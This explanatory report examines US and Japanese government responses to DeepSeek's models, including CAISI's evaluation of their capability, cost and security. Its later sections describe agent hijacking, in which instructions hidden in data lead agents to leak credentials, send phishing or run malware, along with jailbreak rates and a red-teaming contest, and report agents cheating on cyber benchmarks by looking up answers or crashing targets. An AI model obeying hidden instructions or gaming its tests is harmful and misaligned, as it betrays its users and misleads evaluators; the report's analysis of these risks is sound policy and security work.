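# How the US and Japanese governments have responded to Chinese AI models since DeepSeek

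## Why did DeepSeek's release call for a government response, and which bodies had to give it?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company, founded in 2023, that develops large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model, which generates a long run of intermediate steps before its answer. These steps help most in mathematics, programming and other work with several stages. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "on par" with o1, the best-known reasoning model at the time, from the American company OpenAI. People could use R1 through a website, developers could pay to build on it, and anyone could download the model itself.

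By January 27 DeepSeek's chatbot had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to Radio Free Asia's *DeepSeek dilemma*. A week later, NASA, the US Navy and the government of Taiwan had told their staff not to use it, and Japan's privacy regulator had published a notice about it.

### Price, ability and open weights

DeepSeek charged developers $0.55 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) and $2.19 per million tokens of output. Verdict compared a DeepSeek price of $0.14 with $7.50 at OpenAI. The $0.14 is DeepSeek's lowest price and applies only to input that its servers have recently processed and kept, but even $0.55 is less than a tenth of OpenAI's $7.50.

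DeepSeek's low price mattered more because the model was good. Since 2022 the US government had restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and DeepSeek said it had done without them. In *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, Matt Pearl and two colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that China "had nearly closed the gap" with American AI companies. They added that if DeepSeek's account of its costs and chips was right, many of those companies' supposed advantages might not exist. Investors seem to have drawn the same conclusion. The chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in one trading session, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the release AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports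 both details, but dates the release to January 27, a week after DeepSeek announced it.

DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the billions of numbers (also called parameters) that training adjusts until a language model's output is useful. OpenAI had kept o1's weights to itself. DeepSeek released R1's under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell them, and added six smaller models that it had trained on R1's output. Even if a government blocks an app or closes an account, it can't recall a file that people all over the world have already copied.

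Pearl and colleagues saw a particular danger here, since anyone who has the weights can also remove the safety training. They cited a test by the network company Cisco in which DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful prompts. Part of this worry applies to American models too, since people can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model. The January 2025 release was new in that a Chinese company had made a model this capable free to download.

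### One document, two routes

Most of the disagreement about Chinese models depends on how people use them. Users of the *hosted service* send their text to DeepSeek's own servers, where the model runs. People can also use *downloaded weights* to run the model on a machine of their choosing, without DeepSeek necessarily knowing.

Suppose a civil servant has a forty-page draft on port security and wants a one-page summary.

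She might paste the draft into DeepSeek's app. The text then goes to servers in China, along with her account details, IP address and device identifiers. In its current privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) tells users that it will "directly collect, process and store" their personal data in the People's Republic of China. It may use what they type to train its models, keeps that input for as long as they have an account, and may share it with public authorities when it believes in good faith that it needs to. The Chinese company collects the data itself, not through a foreign subsidiary. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the company alone controls European users' data from the moment it collects them.

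Users who read DeepSeek's terms could know from very early on where their data went. BGR, a technology news site, quoted an early policy that named "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China", and the Japanese regulator had summarized the policy the same way by February 3, 2025. The IAPP analysis also states that the first policy did not give the location and that DeepSeek disclosed it only in an update of February 14, which looks wrong.

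Storage in China matters because Article 7 of the country's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Pearl and colleagues argue that this gives Chinese agencies access to DeepSeek's user data without the legal process that a country under the rule of law would require. The US Department of Homeland Security later took the same view in an order against DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the department warned that government staff's prompts could yield "actionable intelligence" on American citizens and programs.

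The Chinese government denies making such demands, and says it has never required companies or individuals to collect or store data for it, according to the Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Tackles Evolving Info Security Concerns*. But the American argument is mostly about what the law permits, not what the government has done so far. Pearl and colleagues do offer some technical evidence. They report that DeepSeek's login page contains code with links to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the United States has banned, and that the security firm SecurityScorecard found undisclosed transmissions to entities linked to the Chinese state. Neither finding shows that Chinese intelligence has read anyone's prompts, but a ministry doesn't need that proof to decide against entering a sensitive document such as a port security plan.

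Some of DeepSeek's risks also apply to American chatbots, but DeepSeek raises the additional concern of which state can demand users' data. *〇〇省 生成AIシステム利活用ルール(ひな形 Ver1.0)* (2025), the Digital Agency's template for Japanese ministries' rules on generative AI, requires staff to understand the risks that any generative AI may leak confidential information or invent facts. It then refers them to a separate notice on DeepSeek.

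Now suppose the ministry's technicians download the weights and install them on a server in the basement. When she pastes in the same draft, it never leaves the building. According to BGR, DeepSeek collects nothing because the user never contacts its servers. A Chinese agency that went to DeepSeek for her text would therefore find none. This setup is less convenient, because R1 does not run on a phone and the full model needs far more hardware than an office computer has.

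A downloaded copy of a model still carries everything that training put into the weights. Chinese rules require chatbots' answers to fit "core socialist values", as Verdict noted, and a Japanese case shows what that can look like. Itsunori Onodera, a legislator from Japan's ruling party, called DeepSeek dangerous in January 2025 because of its output on the Senkaku islands, which Japan administers and China claims. According to Radio Free Asia, the chatbot described them as having "always been an inherent part of Chinese territory". If the port in the draft lies near those islands, the summary might repeat the Chinese position or leave out the Japanese one, and a busy reader might not notice. Onodera's example is weaker evidence about the weights than it seems, because it came from the chatbot, and a company that hosts a model can add filters that a downloaded copy lacks. Somebody has to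 test the weights themselves to find out what they contain.

The draft itself could also contain a hidden instruction for whatever AI system processes it. If the model only writes summaries, the worst result is a bad summary, but if the ministry has made it an agent that can send email or open files, it may act on the instruction. This attack is known as agent hijacking, and American testers later found DeepSeek's models more prone to it than American ones. They also found them more open to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks are a bigger problem for a chatbot that a ministry offers to the public than for one official with one document.

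Homeland Security also cited the risk that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That is reasonable to check before installing any large file from an unfamiliar source. However, the security research that Bot Mutiny describes in the order found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is part of the hosted service, so it is weak evidence about the weights.

Offices often fall between these two cases. A cloud company outside China can run R1 on its own servers, so the draft goes to that company, which must handle it under the laws that apply to it. A software firm can also sell a summarizing tool that quietly sends the text to DeepSeek in China. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover what such a firm collects from its users. The civil servant may be unable to tell which kind of tool she has.

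So a government that wanted to respond had two rather different jobs. It needed someone who knew the law to read the hosted service's terms and issue any warning or ban, and someone to run the downloaded model and measure what it does.

### Who could test, advise or forbid

| Body | Test models | Advise | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the testing center of the US standards agency NIST | Yes | Yes | No |
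| US Department of Homeland Security | Not its role here | Yes, through its cybersecurity agency | Yes, for federal civilian agencies |
| Japan AISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute | Methods and tools; its own testing capacity is still a plan | Yes | No |
| PPC, Japan's privacy regulator | No | Yes | Only where a business breaks privacy law |
| Japan's Digital Agency | No | Yes | Not alone; it works through rules that the ministries adopt jointly |
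| Japan's national cybersecurity office | No | Yes | Not under the DeepSeek notice |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute when R1 came out and was renamed in June 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it is the government's main point of contact for companies on AI testing, and it runs public benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models) as well as private ones it built with universities and other agencies. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and publish the results.

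A ban goes through a different process, set by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in which a council of officials from several departments reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. Under the membership rule published on GovInfo, the government's document service, a senior official from the White House budget office chairs the council, and Homeland Security, Defense, Justice, the intelligence director's office and Commerce all have seats. *Off the Supply Chain*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that one of three authorities can then issue the order: Homeland Security for civilian agencies, Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Because Commerce has a seat, a CAISI test result could in principle contribute to a ban, although CAISI itself has no vote.

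By January 2025 this process had existed for more than six years, but nobody had used it to issue an order. The intelligence director issued the first one later that year, against the software company Acronis. Homeland Security's order on DeepSeek is dated July 2026, a year and a half after R1's release.

The ban in the federal regulation, as published in the eCFR, covers only the federal government, federal contractors and their subcontractors. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) likewise reports that American businesses and private citizens may still use DeepSeek's products under the removal order.

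An agency can control its own computers without waiting for any of this, so the first American restrictions came within days, while the general one took much longer. *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) describes a NASA memo of January 31, 2025 that barred staff from using DeepSeek with the agency's data or on its devices, and a similar notice in the House of Representatives.

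Japan's AI Safety Institute, set up in February 2024, does little testing of its own. *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), its annual report, describes a body that supports the government with research, evaluation methods and standards, on instructions from the Cabinet Office and the ministries. The report lists the institute's ability to carry out evaluations itself under future work. The institute had about 30 people in March 2026, compared with about 200 at its British counterpart.

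Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) enforces the country's privacy law and can order businesses to correct violations, but in DeepSeek's case it only published information. Hiroshima University's *Notice Concerning Generated AI such as DeepSeek, etc* reproduces the main points of what the PPC published on February 3, 2025, which are that DeepSeek stores the data on servers in China and that Chinese law applies to them. The commission said it stepped in because the company's privacy policy existed only in Chinese and English. Its remit covers leaked state secrets and slanted summaries only if they involve personal data.

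The Digital Agency, which runs digital policy across the ministries, and the national cybersecurity office in the Cabinet Secretariat are responsible for the government's own use of AI. In early 2025, the cybersecurity office was still called the National Center of Incident Readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity. Ministries had already agreed in May 2023 on how staff could use ChatGPT and similar services, as recorded in *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ(第2.1版)* (2025) by デジタル社会推進会議幹事会, a joint board of senior officials. The board can also adopt rules that ministries must follow, and in May 2025 it adopted rules for buying and using generative AI, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2025).

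The board took a lighter measure on DeepSeek itself. In a notice dated February 6, 2025, it told government bodies to ask the cybersecurity center and the Digital Agency for advice and then decide for themselves whether to use the service. The blog post *Japanese government agencies warned about generative AI developed by China's Deepseek* (2025) copies a report on the notice by the broadcaster NHK.

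## Did the US evaluation of September 2025 show DeepSeek's models to be weaker and more expensive?

CAISI, the American testing center, found DeepSeek's models weaker, more expensive to use, less secure and more censored than the leading American ones. It published its evaluation on September 30, 2025, eight months after R1 came out. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, this was the first comprehensive comparison by a government agency.

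DeepSeek's models were weaker than the best American models, though the gap ranged from very large to almost nothing depending on the task. The claim that they were more expensive is less well supported, because it rests on a comparison with one American model, GPT-5-mini, at DeepSeek prices that soon fell.

### The models and the tests

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models were the original R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1, which came out in August. Three of the American models were from OpenAI: GPT-5, its flagship at the time, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and gpt-oss. The fourth was Anthropic's Opus 4, also a large commercial model. Of the four, only gpt-oss is an open-weight model, as R1 is.

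The comparison used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* names many of the public ones, including SWE-bench Verified for software engineering, MMLU-Pro and GPQA for knowledge, and three mathematics contests. CAISI kept some of the others private.

*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Hartford, calls these private tests "secret benchmarks" and the whole evaluation a "political hit piece". Hartford makes "uncensored" AI models and so is hardly neutral, but outsiders can't check a score on a test they can't see. Private tests do avoid a problem with public benchmarks, whose questions tend to end up in training data, so that a model can score well because it was trained on the answers. The most important scores here don't depend on private tests. Cybench, which shows the widest gap, is public, and so are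 SWE-bench Verified and MMLU-Pro, so a skeptic with enough computing power can run DeepSeek's models on all three.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of sending questions to the developer's servers. This can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of the other three models private. Their scores therefore describe the downloaded weights, not the hosted service. Hartford accuses NIST of blurring the two, which may be a fair complaint about the public messaging, but the tests kept them separate. Hartford also objects that CAISI included no other open models. It did include gpt-oss, but not Meta's Llama or the models of the French company Mistral.

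### Where the gap was wide and where it was small

In December 2025, when CAISI tested a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, it listed its scores on eight of the benchmarks side by side. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, using figures from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. GPT-5-mini is not included.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
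|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cyber | Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| Knowledge | MMMLU | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| Science | GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
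| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

GPT-5 beats V3.1 in every row. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an AI agent has to find a hidden string of text, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the scores were nearly the same, with GPT-5 at 89.8% and V3.1 at 89.0%.

All the models in the table score nearly 90% on MMLU-Pro and fall within five points of each other, including R1, which did far worse than V3.1 on most other tests. MMLU-Pro is therefore not much use for ranking these models, and the small gap on it doesn't quite prove that they know equally much.

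The gap may also widen in cyber tasks because a hacking exercise needs a long chain of actions, whereas a multiple-choice question needs one answer. If a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 60% of such tasks, while one that does so 98% of the time will finish about 36%. This example exaggerates the effect because real agents can notice a mistake and try again, but a slightly less reliable model can still do much worse on long tasks.

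NIST's summary of the gap is easy to misread. It reports that the best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cyber than the best DeepSeek model, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives a range of 20% to 80%. Both figures are relative. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real faults in open-source software, Opus 4 solved about 22% more tasks than V3.1, a difference of only 12 percentage points. Tom's Hardware applied the 20% to 80% range to the American models' lead in general, which can't be right because their lead on MMLU-Pro is about 1%. The Commerce Secretary's description of DeepSeek as "trailing far behind" also fits the cyber scores much better than the knowledge scores.

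Some of the Cybench gap may come from cheating. In a review of its test logs, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by looking up the answer online, and none in which R1 or R1-0528 did. Three false solutions would have added 7.5 points to GPT-5's score if CAISI had run each of the 40 tasks once. They probably added less, because GPT-5's score of 73.5% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks, so CAISI must have averaged several runs. Either way, most of the 33-point gap remains. The review also found some cheating on CVE-Bench, where agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting a known software flaw as they were supposed to.

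The choice of American model matters more than the cheating does. Opus 4 led V3.1 by only 7 points on Cybench, and V3.1 beat Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics contests. Against gpt-oss, V3.1 won six of the eight tests and lost only the two cyber ones. The last comparison is the useful one for an office that wants to run a model on its own machines, because it can't download GPT-5 or Opus 4. On these scores, such an office would often have been better off with the Chinese model, unless it wanted help with cybersecurity. (gpt-oss is a much smaller model and needs less hardware, so the contest isn't quite even.)

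How far behind DeepSeek looked also depended on when the model was released. R1 solved 16.7% of Cybench in CAISI's tests, while V3.1, released seven months later, solved 40.0% and also more than doubled R1's score on SWE-bench Verified. Tom's Hardware pointed out that DeepSeek released another model, V3.2-Exp, the same week as the evaluation, "possibly rendering some of these tests moot". That goes too far for the capability scores, since a new release doesn't change how V3.1 did and a 33-point gap would be a lot to close in one step, but it is a better objection to the cost result.

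According to Daily Security Review, CAISI found that developers' self-reported scores tended to be optimistic, especially in software engineering, and attributed this to chance and to differences in agent set-ups, token budgets and tools. CAISI acknowledges that its own scores on SWE-bench Verified are usually lower than other evaluators'. So the comparison between two models in CAISI's table is more reliable than either model's score.

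### How a cheap model can cost more

In a heading in its summary, NIST states that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", which is odd because their low prices were a large part of the alarm eight months earlier, in January 2025. NIST supports this with a figure for one American model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5-mini. That model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to perform at a similar level across the 13 performance benchmarks, so work that cost $1 with GPT-5-mini cost about $1.54 with V3.1.

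CAISI did not compare prices per token. It compared what it costs to get a task done, which is what a customer ends up paying for. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, from a firm that studies the AI and chip industries, calls cost per task the "true north star metric" for the same reason. The fullest account of CAISI's method is in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, and the 2025 calculation was probably similar:

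1. CAISI looks for an American model to compare with. In 2026 it ruled out those that scored significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, and only one was left.
2. It gives both models the same tasks and counts the tokens that each one reads and writes.
3. It multiplies these counts by the developers' list prices.
4. It averages the cost over the tasks that both models solved.

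Developers charge separately for input and output, and give a discount on cached input (the kind behind DeepSeek's $0.14 price). The third step therefore comes to:

*cost of a task = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price)*

A model with lower prices per token can still cost more to use if it needs more tokens. *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)*, a page on Princeton University's leaderboard for AI agents, lists V3.1 at $0.60 per million input tokens and $1.70 per million output tokens. Future AGI's *DeepSeek R1 vs GPT-5 mini* lists GPT-5-mini at $0.25 and $2.00. If each model is given a 500-token mathematics problem and generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, V3.1 costs 1.73 cents and GPT-5-mini costs 2.01 cents. If V3.1 instead needs 13,000 tokens to reach the same answer, its cost rises to 2.24 cents and GPT-5-mini is cheaper.

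Agents use many more tokens because they usually send the model everything that has happened so far at each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent that finishes in 20 steps sends 420,000 input tokens in total. One that finishes in 30 steps sends 930,000, more than twice as many for 50% more steps. Caching removes much of the extra cost, but not all of it.

GPT-5-mini's list price for input was less than half of V3.1's, although Chinese models' tokens are usually described as cheap. If both models used 420,000 tokens of uncached input and 10,000 of output on an agent task, GPT-5-mini would cost about 13 cents and V3.1 about 27 cents. So GPT-5-mini could have cost less in the evaluation because of lower prices, fewer tokens or both.

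Ticong attributes V3.1's higher cost to retries and extra passes, and attributes those partly to slower responses and a smaller context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A small window could well force an agent to repeat work, but slow responses don't add tokens to the bill.

CAISI's method might have slightly understated DeepSeek's relative cost. If CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, as it did in 2026, it ignored the cost of failed attempts. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* recommends dividing the full cost of the work by the number of successful tasks. OpenAI has an interest in this measure because it sells some of the more expensive models, but the calculation is sensible. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per success. V3.1 would look worse on this measure if it failed more often than GPT-5-mini,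 and Ticong reports that GPT-5-mini "matched or beat" it.

### Was one American model enough?

GPT-5-mini was a reasonable choice, because someone satisfied with V3.1's ability wants to know whether any other model does the same work for less, and one cheaper model is enough to show that. Daily Security Review reports that CAISI chose a smaller American model to match V3.1's performance and acknowledged the limits of the comparison.

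One model is not enough to show that American models are generally cheaper, and the larger ones were usually far more expensive. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that, at April 2025 prices, running Cybench cost about $197 with GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's most expensive model or close to it, and $1.57 with R1. If CAISI had used GPT-4.5 for its comparison, it could have reported that the American model cost more than a hundred times as much.

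Later tests with other models also suggest that DeepSeek's models cost less to use. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on earth science, includes DeepSeek's small V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's large models. V4 Flash used nearly twice as many tokens per task (about 390,000 against 206,000), but OpenAI's listed price per token was over a hundred times higher, so the whole evaluation cost $44 with V4 Flash and $2,502 with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, at 81.7 against 73.5. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar cost difference in cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On tasks that both models solved reliably, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost 28 cents.

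A model can lose a price advantage of 20% or 50% by using extra tokens, but it would have to be extremely inefficient to lose a hundredfold advantage. CAISI could find DeepSeek's models more expensive only because OpenAI sold a small model at about DeepSeek's own prices.

### What the price cuts did to the result

DeepSeek's next model was cheaper. LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp vs GPT-5.1 Codex Mini* (2026) lists V3.2-Exp at $0.27 per million tokens of input and $0.41 of output, which is 55% and 76% less than the V3.1 prices above. If V3.2-Exp needed the same number of tokens as V3.1, and the price of cached input also fell by at least 55%, the work that cost $1.54 with V3.1 would have cost 69 cents or less. GPT-5-mini's cost advantage would have become a disadvantage of about the same size.

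This is a rough calculation, because V3.2-Exp may have used more or fewer tokens and CAISI may have used somewhat different prices. But a price cut of more than 50% would eliminate a 35% difference unless something else also changed. The objection seems right to me if CAISI's result is read as advice on what to buy in October 2025, though the result is still valid as a measurement of V3.1 at the earlier prices.

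 Princeton's leaderboard shows how strongly the assumed price drives such results. It has two pages for V3.1 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Both give an accuracy of 20%. The page with the prices used above puts the cost of the run at $12.55, while *DeepSeek V3.1* assumes $0.20 for input and $0.80 for output and arrives at $4.38. If both pages describe the same run, as the identical accuracy suggests, the two totals imply about 18.5 million tokens of input and 0.84 million of output. The same tokens can then be priced at other models' rates:

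| Prices applied to the same tokens | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.1, higher listing | $0.60 | $1.70 | $12.55 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 | $2.00 | about $6.30 |
| V3.2-Exp | $0.27 | $0.41 | about $5.35 |
| V3.1, lower listing | $0.20 | $0.80 | $4.38 |

GPT-5-mini costs half as much as V3.1 under one price listing and over 40% more under the other, although neither model behaves differently.

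An open-weight model can have several prices because any cloud company may host it and set its own price. Price Per Token's *DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus vs GPT-5 Mini* lists an updated V3.1 as cheaper than GPT-5-mini for both input and output. Other hosts can charge more than DeepSeek does. Future AGI lists R1 on Microsoft's cloud at $1.35 for input and $5.40 for output, about two and a half times what DeepSeek charged at launch. An office that avoids DeepSeek's servers for privacy reasons may therefore pay more. An office that runs the model on its own hardware pays for chips and electricity instead of tokens, so CAISI's 35% figure doesn't apply to it.

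The cost difference may also have varied a good deal between tasks, which the average does not show. When CAISI repeated the exercise in 2026, the result favored DeepSeek, but V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper than its American comparator to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

### What the download counts can show

CAISI also looked at how widely people had adopted Chinese models. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to almost eleven times the earlier level. Ticong puts the rise at "more than 1,000%", but NIST's own wording is safer.

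The increase is good evidence of interest among developers but much weaker evidence of use. One developer may download a model five times and never use it, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of customers. Download counts also leave out people who use DeepSeek's app, since they don't download any weights. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), notes that open models can run on anyone's infrastructure and that "no central data source has the full picture".

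Queries and downloads can rank the models differently. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month. But the American model gpt-oss had roughly twice as many downloads as R1, or more, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. This follows from figures for Kimi K2 Thinking, whose first-month downloads were 10% of R1's at the same age and less than 5% of gpt-oss's.

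NIST credits R1 with driving the adoption of Chinese models. The timing fits, but other Chinese companies were also releasing more models. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes how Baidu and Moonshot moved from mostly closed models toward open ones between February and July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models became the most downloaded family on the site in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads there and American developers for 15.8%, a much smaller gap than a rise of nearly 1,000% might suggest. Qwen has kept its position since. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) counted over 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

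Hartford objects that NIST counted local downloads while warning of risks to national security. The download figures are irrelevant to data collection, which happens only through the hosted service. But vulnerability to hijacking and a political slant can come with the weights, and may pass into models that other developers build from them. Downloads are relevant to those risks, although they don't show how many copies are in use.

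## Did the same evaluation show DeepSeek's models to be less secure and more censored?

Yes, and the differences in security were much larger than those in ability. DeepSeek's models followed hidden instructions and answered harmful requests far more often than the leading American models did. They also repeated the Chinese government's claims more often, though still infrequently. But NIST's best-known figure on security leaves out gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the evaluation, which did nearly as badly as DeepSeek's models. CAISI also did not test for spying, the most common fear about Chinese AI.

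### Agent hijacking

CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment, hid malicious instructions in their data, and counted how often the agents followed them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the rates for three kinds of malicious action. The last row of the table shows their average.

| Action the agent attempted | DeepSeek R1-0528 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 and Opus 4, average |
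|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out the user's login credentials | 37% | 27% | 4% |
| Sending phishing emails | 48% | 48% | 3% |
| Downloading or running malware | 49% | 28% | 4% |
| Average | 44.7% | 34.3% | 3.7% |

NIST reports that agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions (44.7 divided by 3.7). NIST chose R1-0528 because it was the most secure of DeepSeek's three models. Daily Security Review attributes the 48% figure for phishing to V3.1, but this is probably a mistake, since Matsuoka's figures for R1-0528 give the same ratio as NIST's.

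This gap is too wide to be explained by chance. Even if each percentage came from only 100 attempts, the typical random error would be about 5 points for R1-0528 and 2 points for the American average. The difference between R1-0528 and gpt-oss on login credentials is less certain, because a 10-point gap could be luck with so few attempts.

CAISI counted an agent as hijacked if it attempted the harmful action, even when its tools blocked the attempt. The rates therefore measure how susceptible the models were to hijacking, not how much damage an office would suffer.

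The ratio of 12 also makes the American models look safer than they are. If each malicious email sent to an agent has an independent 4% chance of working, an attacker who sends 20 has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If each has a 45% chance, the attacker needs only five to reach 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that ignores an email once will probably ignore the same email again, but an attacker can change the wording.

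A later contest had a similar result. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each. According to OpenAI, CAISI also found a way to take over an American product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, by combining a hijacking attack with two ordinary software flaws.

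Matsuoka points out another limitation: CAISI did not adapt its attacks to each model in the DeepSeek evaluation. NIST had itself warned about this in an earlier post on hijacking tests. An updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted CAISI's existing attacks much better than its predecessor did, but new attacks that CAISI wrote for it succeeded far more often. American developers may have trained their models against well-known attacks, in which case a determined attacker would find a smaller gap than 12 to 1.

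The models would probably still rank in the same order, though. In the contest, attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way around. An attack that hijacks GPT-5 would therefore probably work on R1-0528 as well.

### Jailbreaking

Unlike hijacking, which harms the user, jailbreaking is an attempt by the user to misuse the model. When CAISI sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

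Ticong, who says the requests included phishing and malware, instead gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. The two accounts are consistent if the DeepSeek range covers R1 and V3.1 but not R1-0528, the most secure of the three. The result agrees with Cisco's earlier test, in which DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful prompts.

The 94% is best read as the share of requests that R1-0528 didn't refuse. The model may have given dangerous help less often, because a model can respond to a jailbreak without giving any real help. For this reason, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a later Chinese model, measured the detail in each answer separately.

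How much the gap matters depends on who controls the model. DeepSeek's weaker safeguards save only a little work for a criminal with some technical skill, who could remove them from the weights anyway. The gap matters more to a ministry with a public chatbot, whose visitors can't alter the model. If the ministry uses R1-0528 without further protection, almost any visitor who has copied a jailbreak from the internet can get it to answer requests it should refuse.

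Hartford, the critic who makes uncensored models, accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak but calls this "a resource issue", arguing that DeepSeek spent less on safety training. He may well be right about the cause, but the ministry's chatbot would give the same answers whatever the reason.

Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University have made a version of R1, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If that is right, others can add much of the missing safety training after DeepSeek releases the weights.

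Hartford also complains that CAISI left out early American models such as GPT-3, from 2020, which might have done just as badly. That may be true, and the comparison would be useful for a history of AI safety, but people choosing a model in 2025 weren't considering GPT-3.

### How much of the gap comes from open weights?

A better objection is that CAISI compared different kinds of product. The companies that host GPT-5 and Opus 4 can filter prompts and answers with separate programs, but downloaded weights come without these filters. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI says it left the filters on when testing the American models' security, to match what the public gets, and turned them off when measuring ability. If it did the same in 2025, the filters may have produced some of the refusals that it credited to American models.

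This is still a fair comparison for an office choosing between the two, because the office would get GPT-5 with filters and R1-0528 without them. It is less fair as a judgment of how DeepSeek trained its models. An office can also add its own protection. Hartford recommends a guard model, a second AI model that checks what goes into and comes out of the main one. CAISI's scores for the bare weights don't measure how well that combination would work.

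Because gpt-oss is an American model with open weights, its results help separate the effect of openness from the effect of the developer. It was about as capable as R1-0528, though R1-0528 beat it on six of the eight benchmarks NIST later listed, several of them narrowly.

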